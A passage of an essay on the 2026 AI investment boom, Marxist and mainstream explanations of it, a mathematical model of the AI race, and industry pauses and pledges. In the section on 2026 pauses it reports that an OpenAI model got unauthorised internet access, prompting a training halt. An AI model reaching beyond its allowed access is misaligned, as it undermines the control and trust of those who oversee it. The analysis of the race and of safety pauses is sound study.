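The best evidence for a surplus is how the companies used to spend their cash. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Companies often do this when they have more money than they want to invest. In the same months of 2026, the two companies spent nothing on buybacks. However, this shift moved money out of the stock market and into construction, the reverse of a flow from production into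 finance. Since the buildings and chips are real, calling the boom speculative has to mean that companies are building on a risky forecast.

In the essay that Janata Weekly reprinted, Foster also writes that the hyperscalers would have needed many years to reach their present level of investment from accumulated profits, and that credit allowed them to do it in "a twinkling of an eye". Marx used this phrase in *Capital* about the joint-stock companies that financed the railways.

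| First nine months | Cash from operations | Spending on buildings and equipment | Share of cash spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $401.7 billion | $257.4 billion | 64% |
| 2026 | $498 billion | $496.7 billion | nearly 100% |

These totals for the four hyperscalers, from the Turkish article, are evidence against Foster's argument, because cash from the companies' own operations could have paid for everything they built, though only just in 2026. (Fitzgerald's total for 2026 is higher, at more than $515 billion, because he includes equipment on finance leases.) Roberts also says that the hyperscalers paid for most of the investment out of their own profits until recently.

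But Foster's claim is becoming more accurate. Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The four hyperscalers and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects that hyperscalers could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover.

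The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a similar forecast from JP Morgan. The bank thought cash flow and high-grade bonds could probably pay for the roughly $700 billion that data centres would need in 2026. By 2030 they would need more than $1.4 trillion a year, which is more than existing markets could supply. If that happens, the boom will depend on lenders in the way Foster describes. But companies that have to borrow can hardly be investing because they have too much cash, so Foster's account of the financing and Baran and Sweezy's theory of the surplus fit different stages of the boom.

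Comparisons with earlier booms depend on what people count. Roberts says that American businesses invested almost $1.5 trillion in IT equipment and software in 2025, against $829 billion in today's money at the peak of the dot-com boom. The economy has grown since then, so the difference is much smaller as a share of national income, roughly 5% against 4.5%. In another article, Roberts cites a narrower estimate from the Bank for International Settlements, which put AI-related investment at about 1% of American GDP, half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom.

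### Long waves and rents

The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel explained booms by long waves, the roughly fifty-year cycles that the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed in the 1920s. As Pasquinelli presents him, Mandel held that capitalism produces its own downturns, but that a new expansion requires a recovery in profits and something from outside to start it, such as a war or a major defeat of the labour movement. In this account, employers also use new technology to break workers' resistance. Mandel connected the first technological revolution with British workers' struggle for a shorter working day, the second with craft unions, and the third with unions on the assembly line. Pasquinelli suggests that AI, the fourth, is directed against knowledge workers.

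The sequence partly fits, since profits did grow faster in the early 2020s, which Roberts attributes to a fall in workers' share of income. But American programmers rarely belonged to unions or went on strike before the boom, so it is hard to see what resistance companies had to break. If each wave lasts fifty years, there have been only about five since the industrial revolution, too few to test the theory. It is also unclear whether AI begins a wave or ends one, since Pasquinelli elsewhere describes ChatGPT as the final stage of Western information technology.

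The last Marxist explanation is that companies spend so much on AI because they expect a few owners to collect rent on it for years. Pasquinelli cites the economists Cédric Durand and Cecilia Rikap, who trace the power of technology companies to their control of knowledge. Durand compares users who depend on a platform to peasants who depended on a lord. Rikap argues that companies such as Google turn knowledge they develop with universities and smaller firms into their own assets. Mandel had already written in the 1970s that technological rents had become the main source of unusually high profits.

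OpenAI's price cuts suggest that model makers still compete. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its lower-cost models and told investors that it might cut them again. A company that controls something customers can't get elsewhere has little reason to charge less.

The owners of data centres may be in a stronger position. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A shortage lets the owners charge more, but it may end when the new data centres open. If prices stay well above costs after that, Durand and Rikap's explanation will look much more plausible.

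### Fictitious capital

Marx distinguishes capital that consists of machines and wages from tradable claims on future income, such as shares and bonds, which he calls fictitious capital. Investors price such a claim by dividing its annual income by the interest rate. At 5% interest, a claim to £100 a year is worth £2,000, and at 4% it is worth £2,500, even if the factory that produces the income hasn't changed. Owners can sell fictitious capital for real money, so it isn't worthless or fraudulent, but its price can diverge from the profits that companies make.

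Anthropic's shares are a good example. In early October 2026, prospective buyers put the company's fair value at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the stock market as a whole fell on 5 November. Two weeks later the company sold its shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and they rose 17% on their first day of trading.

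Companies that own shares in AI firms can report a rise in the value of those shares as profit. Roberts reports that $77 billion of unrealised gains on Anthropic shares made up more than two thirds of Alphabet's earnings in one quarter of 2026. No customer paid this money, and Alphabet would have to report a loss if the shares fell far enough. In Marx's terms the gains are not surplus value, so anyone who calculates the rate of profit from company accounts has to leave them out.

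Roberts also describes circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, the laboratory spends the money on renting computing power, and the data centre's owner spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker has $10 billion of sales, but so far no customer outside the circle has paid for anything. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft among the companies that privately bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Some of these companies supply what Anthropic needs to run its models. Such deals are sound if outside customers eventually pay enough for the AI laboratory's services. Otherwise, they temporarily hide the shortfall in revenue.

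The promise of AGI can support a very high valuation even if investors think it unlikely. Suppose a company will probably earn $20 billion a year from ordinary software but has a 5% chance of building AGI and earning $2 trillion a year. If investors want a 10% return, the software business is worth $200 billion and the AGI business $20 trillion. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.95 × $0.2 trillion + 0.05 × $20 trillion = $1.19 trillion.

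About 84% of this value comes from the unlikely case. This calculation assumes that shareholders could keep the $2 trillion, which competition, taxes or a loss of control over the system might prevent. If investors lower the probability of the unlikely case to 2%, the company is worth only about $600 billion, although its sales haven't changed. A company that needs investors therefore gains from talk of AGI, whether or not AGI is coming.

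The hyperscalers seem to rely on this promise less. Fitzgerald counted how often they mentioned superintelligence when reporting their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google for the third quarter of 2026. Their executives talked about demand for cloud computing.

### What AI earns

Anthropic's prospectus is the best source so far on whether a leading AI laboratory can make money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, and half-year figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited. Even so, these results are evidence against the claim in Storm's *Russell's Teapot* that the business models of AI firms will in all likelihood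 never be profitable. They also make Roberts's June 2026 description of Anthropic as loss-making look out of date.

OpenAI's latest revenue figure is a run rate, which companies usually calculate by multiplying the most recent month's revenue by twelve. OpenAI told investors in October that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers, which relays a Reuters report based on an unnamed source. The figure is unaudited, and a fast-growing company's run rate is always higher than its revenue over the past year.

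Cloud revenue is a broader measure, because it includes ordinary websites and storage as well as AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud division took in $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Amazon's AWS took in $46 billion. Together that is about $110 billion a quarter, or $440 billion a year. This total already includes what AI laboratories pay for computing, so adding the laboratories' own revenue would count some of the money twice.

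Roberts writes that the hyperscalers would need another $2–5 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on their investments. He doesn't explain the range, but a rough calculation shows that its lower end is plausible. JP Morgan expects the data centres built between 2026 and 2030 to cost $5–7 trillion. Google says that about 65% of its spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last longer. Applied to $5 trillion, that split gives $3.25 trillion of equipment and $1.75 trillion of buildings. If the buildings last twenty years, replacing both would cost about $630 billion a year. A 10% return on $5 trillion adds $500 billion, so the owners would need about $1.1 trillion a year before they paid for electricity or staff.

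Roberts calls his target a tall order. If cloud revenue kept growing by 40% a year, about as fast as AWS grew in the latest quarter, it would pass $2 trillion in four and a half years. The target is not absurd, but few businesses of this size have grown so fast for so long.

Customers will pay that much only if AI is worth it to them. Roberts wrote in June 2026 that, in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, AI use among companies with 50 or more employees had not grown since the second quarter of 2025. He added that businesses were still unsure how to use AI effectively. These findings give reason to doubt that revenue will keep doubling. But the survey figure measures whether firms use AI, so it would not show a large increase in spending by firms that already use it.

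### Ordinary expected returns

Economists who don't use Marx's theory explain the investment more simply. They say companies invest because they expect to earn more than the investment costs. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and should bring in $22 million a year for six years after running costs. Money that arrives later is worth less. If the owner could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the six payments are worth only $95.8 million today, so the owner shouldn't build it.

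Two changes could lead the company to build the data centre. If other investments paid only 7%, the same payments would be worth $104.9 million. If the company still wanted 10% but expected AI to bring in $25 million a year, those payments would be worth $108.9 million. Brenner and Roberts's explanation relies on the first change, because poor opportunities elsewhere make a mediocre data centre look attractive, while enthusiasm about AI produces the second. Interest rates were higher during the AI boom than in most of the 2010s, so higher expected income from AI probably mattered more.

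Amazon makes this kind of case. It believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in five to ten years. From the current level of about $184 billion, that requires growth of 18% a year for ten years or 40% a year for five. Amazon has an interest in sounding confident, but its forecast is specific enough that results could prove it wrong.

This account explains each company's decision better than it explains total investment. If four companies each expect to win 40% of a market, some of them must be wrong. An economist can explain their mistake by overconfidence, or by managers who fear missing a boom more than losing money in one, while a Marxist would say that companies can't stop investing while their rivals continue. They disagree more about why so many companies expect profits in the same market than about whether companies seek profit.

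Different data could support each explanation or count against it:

| Explanation | Support | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from low profits | Profit rates outside technology fell before AI spending rose | Those rates were steady or rising |
| Surplus of monopolies | Hyperscalers had idle cash and few other good investments before the boom | They gave up equally profitable projects to build data centres |
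| Long waves | Labour lost strength and profits recovered in many countries before the boom, and investment then spreads beyond technology | Investment stays in technology and profits elsewhere don't improve |
| Rent on knowledge | Prices stay far above costs after the shortage of computing power ends | Prices fall along with costs and customers switch suppliers |
| Expected returns | Companies spend less when their own forecasts get worse | They keep spending after those forecasts show a loss |

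The forecasts in the last row would be the most useful evidence, but companies rarely publish them. More than one explanation may be right. For example, low returns elsewhere could have attracted investors to technology companies, while the companies built data centres because they expected to collect rent.

### What a crash would show

Roberts (2025), in *Silicon mountain*, argues that the bubble will certainly burst. Because he gives no date, the prediction is hard to prove wrong.

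Share prices fell sharply in November 2026. On 5 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). By 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was 17% below its October record. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) attributes the fall to doubts about AI spending, but also to inflation of 3.8%, new tariffs and a possible rise in interest rates. The index then recovered part of the loss, closing on 2 December at 27,368 points (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss*, 2026), about 13% below the record.

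A fall with so many causes doesn't show which theory of the boom is right. Alphabet's fall on 29 October is more informative. The day after Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, its shares lost almost 13%, or $500 billion, in the worst trading day in its history. Investors could see that customers wanted AI, but they worried about what it cost and about slower growth in Google's search business, which AI might be replacing.

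Anthropic's shares may well fall too. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial company Truist of 32 of the biggest stock market listings. More than half of the shares lost at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading. A fall of that size would be painful for investors, but it is common enough that it would be weak evidence about AI.

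Even a severe crash would be weak evidence of what the technology can do. Trains kept running after railway shares fell in the 1840s. Roberts reports that after the dot-com crash, American private fixed investment fell by more than 12.7% between 2000 and the end of 2002. People kept using the internet, and Amazon survived although its shares had lost more than 90% of their value. Anyone relying on share prices would have wrongly concluded in 1999 that the internet would soon make most internet companies rich, and in 2002 that it had failed. Roberts accepts that AI may eventually raise profits and productivity, though he expects the bubble to burst first.

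AI equipment may be less useful after a crash than railways were, because tracks last for decades and servers last about six years. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and the trained models wouldn't disappear. Companies would probably train new models more slowly if they could no longer raise money for chips.

A crash could also make the surviving firms more profitable. In the example at the start, a firm with £75 million of surplus value and a £50 million wage bill has a profit rate of 37.5% if its machines cost £150 million. If it buys the same machines from a bankrupt rival for £100 million, the rate rises to 50%. An article in New Left Review similarly argues that the leading technology companies could benefit from upheaval in the industry, and that even a series of failures wouldn't make them change course.

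The most telling evidence would be whether customers keep using AI at prices that cover its costs. Roberts says that AI companies charge less than the cost of computing, and that demand would fall if they charged the full price. If a crash ended the cheap funding, companies would have to raise their prices or cut their costs. If use then fell sharply at the higher prices, that would show that investors had been paying for much of the demand. Continued use at prices that covered the costs would show that the technology worked, although investors had overpaid for it.

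## Competition as the cause of the AI race

An AI company that doubts whether its next model will pay for itself may build it anyway, because it expects to lose customers to a rival if it stops. Marx thought competition puts every capitalist under this pressure, and many AI-risk researchers fear that it leads companies to neglect safety. In 2026, several AI companies paused some of their work and asked for limits on the rest, which provides an unusual test of the idea.

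### The "coercive law of competition"

Suppose every firm in an industry needs ten hours of labour to make a good, including the labour in the materials. In Marx's theory the good is worth ten hours, and for simplicity it also sells for that. Then one firm finds a way to make it in six. It can now produce more, so it needs more customers and lowers its price to nine. That is still three hours more than the labour each unit takes. Marx calls the gain extra surplus value. In his example, an article is worth twelve pence, and one manufacturer learns to make it at a value of nine and sells it for ten.

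Suppose a firm using the old method sells each unit for ten hours' worth of money, spends eight on wages and materials, and keeps two as profit. When it has to match the price of nine, its profit halves. Once most firms use the new method and the price falls to six, it loses two on every unit, so it has to adopt the method or close. The first firm to adopt the method also loses its extra gain, because the price now equals the six hours each unit takes to make.

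Marx calls this a "coercive law of competition", though nobody makes or enforces it. A commentary on the website communist.red explains that such laws arise from what individual capitalists do, yet bind each of them. For Marx, the underlying cause is the pursuit of surplus value, which competition makes each owner feel as a motive. He compares competition to the apparent motion of the planets and stars, which people can understand only if they know the real motion.

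AI laboratories fit this description fairly well. The laboratory with the best model can win customers or charge more until the others catch up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

In Marx's account, the race between companies has no end point. A laboratory that falls six weeks behind loses roughly six weeks of extra profit, and can then copy what its rivals did. Some people in the industry expect a different kind of race, in which models soon do most of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). A small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up, so a company that paused even briefly could lose for good.

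### When the rivals are states

Governments also compete over AI, and Marx's example of firms in a market doesn't cover them. The Russian Marxist Nikolai Bukharin tried to extend the theory in *Imperialism and World Economy*, written in 1915. He argued that the large firms of each country were merging with one another and with the state. In his view, competition therefore weakened at home but continued between countries, which could fight with tariffs and armies as well as prices.

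Foster's essay in Janata Weekly similarly describes AI as a field of imperial struggle, in which a few giant companies control the computing power and the American state buys their products for war and surveillance. Foster also says that the state has let these companies go ahead with few real legal constraints. That claim was too simple even a few months later. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July the Trump administration had spent two months restricting advanced models. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Bukharin's theory explains these restrictions better than Foster's, because a state that competes with other states has a reason to limit what its own companies sell.

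Workers Power's *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a review on a British Trotskyist website, attributes the race both to the anarchy of the market, monopolies and the profit motive, and to great-power rivalry. The book under review, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Workers Power finds their case for the danger compelling but rejects their remedy, a treaty that would put all powerful computing under monitoring, with consequences for countries that refused to join, including attacks on their data centres. Workers Power calls this utopian and dangerous, and wants workers to take over the technology companies instead.

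Bombing data centres could start a war. But a workers' government in Britain or America would still have to decide what to do if other countries kept building, and Workers Power has no answer to that. Such a government would need a treaty too, or would have to join the race.

Marxists have long disagreed about whether such treaties can last. Karl Kautsky suggested in 1914 that the great powers might form a kind of cartel and exploit the world together, which he called ultra-imperialism. Lenin replied two years later that any such alliance would be only a truce, because countries grow at different speeds and a deal that matches their strength when they sign it will eventually no longer match it. Applied to AI, his argument implies that an agreement that preserved America's lead over China would become fragile as China caught up.

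### A model of the race

Researchers who worry about AI risk have modelled the race mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

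A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e on average, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal:

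se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team with a small lead has to take risks to stay ahead. The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas when µ = 1.

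| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. This is worrying for today's laboratories, because independent testers publish scores for new AI models soon after release. The percentages only illustrate how the model works, and nobody can measure e or µ for real companies.

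Armstrong and colleagues take the teams' preferences as given, but Marx's theory helps to explain them. When a company loses its customers to a rival, its owners don't share the rival's profits, so the rival's success hurts them even if it is good for everyone else. Profit also makes a working system hard to shut down. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a journalist's summary of his article for the American socialist magazine, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange.

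If ownership causes hostility, shared ownership should reduce it. Alphabet, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, so it profits if Anthropic wins. But hostility can also have political causes. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he could believe this even if Anthropic had no shareholders.

### When can competitors hold back?

Marx's theory explains less about when restraint can last. Suppose two laboratories each earn $3 billion a month when both race and $5 billion when both keep an agreement to hold back, because they spend less on training. A laboratory that secretly breaks the agreement earns $8 billion a month until its rival finds out, after which both go back to racing.

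If a company breaks its word and its rival finds out after a month, the company has gained $3 billion. It then loses $2 billion a month, so two months later it is worse off than if it had kept its word. If the rival takes a year to find out, the company has gained $36 billion, which would take 18 months of racing to wipe out. It may never lose that gain if it has used the year to build a system that nobody can match. Restraint is therefore easier to keep up when companies can check on each other quickly and a short lead doesn't decide the contest. Marx explains why the laboratory wants the $8 billion, but he doesn't explain how to tell these cases apart.

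Marx described attempts at restraint in the chapter of *Capital* on the working day. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked Parliament for a law on child labour. They disliked the long hours children worked in their potteries, but said no agreement among manufacturers could prevent this. A few years later, when cotton was expensive, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for fewer hours. The richer owners used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones.

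So Marx's theory is consistent with capitalists sometimes wanting limits. It implies that they struggle to keep voluntary ones, that anyone who ignores a voluntary limit may profit by doing so, and that those who want limits will ask for a law.

### The pledges and pauses of 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened this promise, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Both theories would predict this change. In the race model, too, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

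By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare. The Staffordshire potters Marx cites in Capital were in a similar position in 1863, when they petitioned for legislation because competition kept them from limiting children's working hours voluntarily.

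In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop methods of controlling the speed of AI progress. The signatories said such methods did not yet exist. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, compared rapidly self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

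Competition constrains a company's owners more than its staff. An engineer who wants a slower race doesn't have to answer to investors, and AI specialists are scarce enough that employers have to pay them some attention. By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, according to the Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Some wanted to stop training new ones. A Marxist could treat this as a workplace conflict over what the company makes, but there is no good evidence of how much it influenced the pauses.

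Some pauses followed security incidents. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its most capable models after one of them got unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said this pause hurt its ability to compete.

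In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and governments to negotiate with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to let in evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

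On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord calling for internal controls and outside auditors. That month the American and Chinese governments also agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow either side down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still supports both cooperating with China and limiting what America exports to it.

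He published this second essay on 30 November, along with news that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until it could detect misuse better. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller training experiments continue, but dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to making them safer.

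OpenAI proposed its own limits the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

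Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. The count comes from Freedom Bunker, an anonymous website, so it needs a better source. If it is right, Google's releases resemble what the richer mill owners did in Blackburn.

### Do the pauses refute the theory?

OpenAI's pause in September refutes the strong version of this claim, that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop while its rivals continue. A weaker version is that companies can hold back only a little on their own, and would hold back more if everyone had to. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic waits only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. But Anthropic calls its rule experimental, so it may simply have started small.

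Some critics think the calls for restraint serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning when he suggested slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture, because big laboratories can afford to comply and small ones can't. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same accusation.

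Marx observed that the Factory Acts helped large factories displace small workshops, which could not afford to comply, and he supported the Acts anyway. A rule can protect the public and favour big companies at the same time, so showing that big companies benefit doesn't settle whether the rule is needed.

A coordinated pause would also look like a cartel, in which firms agree to limit competition to protect their profits. In the example of the ten-hour good, the firms might all have preferred that nobody adopt the six-hour method, because they would have kept the old price and avoided buying new equipment. A Lawfare article raises the concern that competition law discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

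So far the companies haven't behaved much like a cartel. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models, each company chose its own pauses, and companies have invited outside evaluators, which a cartel would have little reason to do. This could change if the companies agreed on a common speed limit. Regulators could then check whether prices rose and whether newcomers could still enter the market.

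Ordinary risk management explains OpenAI's pauses better, since most followed incidents. A company that loses control of its models may face lawsuits, restrictions and frightened customers. In the race model too, a team gains nothing from a disaster it causes, so teams usually take some precautions. Anthropic says no incident led to its delay in November, but it could have wanted to prevent one.

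Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for waiting six weeks. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose by about 8% on the news. If shareholders had thought the delay would lose the company its place in the race, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially as Anthropic had also just proposed a law that would slow its rivals.

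Amodei believes that competition can encourage caution. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls this a race to the top. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a possible example. But competition also limited how fully the companies kept the promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving evaluators everything that employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

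Marxists risk having a theory that fits any outcome. They can say that competition forces companies to race, and that companies that pause are protecting their profits or forming a cartel. To be useful, the theory has to rule something out in advance. For example, it could predict that a laboratory that holds back alone will lose customers or investors and resume within a few months. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January. If Anthropic stopped for a year while Google continued, and still kept its customers, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

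Competition doesn't always make products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely and have an excellent safety record. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former American official, says the AI industry could measure success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. But passengers notice crashes, and inspectors can ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas no American agency has the power over AI training that Amodei wants Congress to create.

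### Would public or non-profit laboratories race?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation so that it would not have to earn money for investors. In 2018 it promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, which in the race model means zero enmity towards that project. But OpenAI needed more money for computing than it could raise from donors, and in 2019 it set up a company that could offer investors a profit. This supports the Marxist account, because it shows that a laboratory that doesn't want profit may still have to promise it to the people who pay for its chips.

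Taxes could fund a state-owned laboratory, but it would still have rivals abroad. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. Tony Cliff, a Marxist who considered the Soviet Union capitalist, argued in the 1940s that military competition forced it to accumulate capital, much as market competition forces a firm to. His argument lets the Marxist explanation cover state-owned laboratories, but only by extending it to any rivalry in which the loser suffers. Armstrong and colleagues' model covers such rivalries without a theory of capital.

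Nationalisation would reduce the number of teams, which usually makes the race in the model safer. But governments may distrust each other more than companies do. In the table, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 67% chance of disaster when capabilities are public, and so do two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging five rival companies into two hostile national projects would in that case leave the risk unchanged. A race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely, according to an article on the EA Forum.

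States can sometimes stop an arms race, however. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and to let inspectors check that they had. The treaty stayed in force for more than thirty years, and Russia took it over when the Soviet Union broke up. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge programme after signing it. Both treaties involved the same two rivals, so the intensity of their competition can't by itself explain why one worked better. Missiles were easier for inspectors to count than biological weapons laboratories were to find, and a treaty on AI would depend on whether inspectors could detect a large training run.

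## Explaining AGI and existential-risk talk as ideology

Many critics think talk of AGI and extinction has less to do with danger than with the interests of the companies that build AI. This is a claim about what causes such talk, so evidence can support or weaken it. It also matters for policy, because governments are unlikely to negotiate a treaty on AI unless they take its dangers seriously.

### What critics think the talk does

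The most common claim is that talk of AGI helps justify investment in AI. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, says that stories about superintelligence justify enormous valuations for companies that can't yet support themselves. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Crawford co-founded, described AGI as central to how AI companies sell themselves to investors. Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, thinks that the dream of AGI explains the spending on AI, because only AGI could make that spending profitable.

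O'Sullivan also thinks warnings of disaster give AI companies power. Developers who say their work could destroy humanity can present themselves as its "reluctant guardians", the only people who know how to prevent the disaster. He observes that this role conveniently requires huge investment and little regulation.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the harm AI does to the climate on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, society should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.

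Other critics say that talk of existential risk is a distraction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the few companies that own most of the computing power. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously, but say that speculation about future disasters draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does now.

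The last claim is that people mistake a product of labour for an independent agent. Portella describes language models as layers of alienated labour from underpaid workers who correct the models' output and writers whose work companies took without permission. In his view, stories about rebellious machines express "misplaced class anxiety". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the machines are manufactured workers who revolt.

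Only this last claim depends on Marx, and Portella takes much of it from Pasquinelli. O'Sullivan, the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch argue from democracy and rights. El Louadi relies on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and on Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit by collecting data on people's behaviour. None of these four arguments depends on the labour theory of value.

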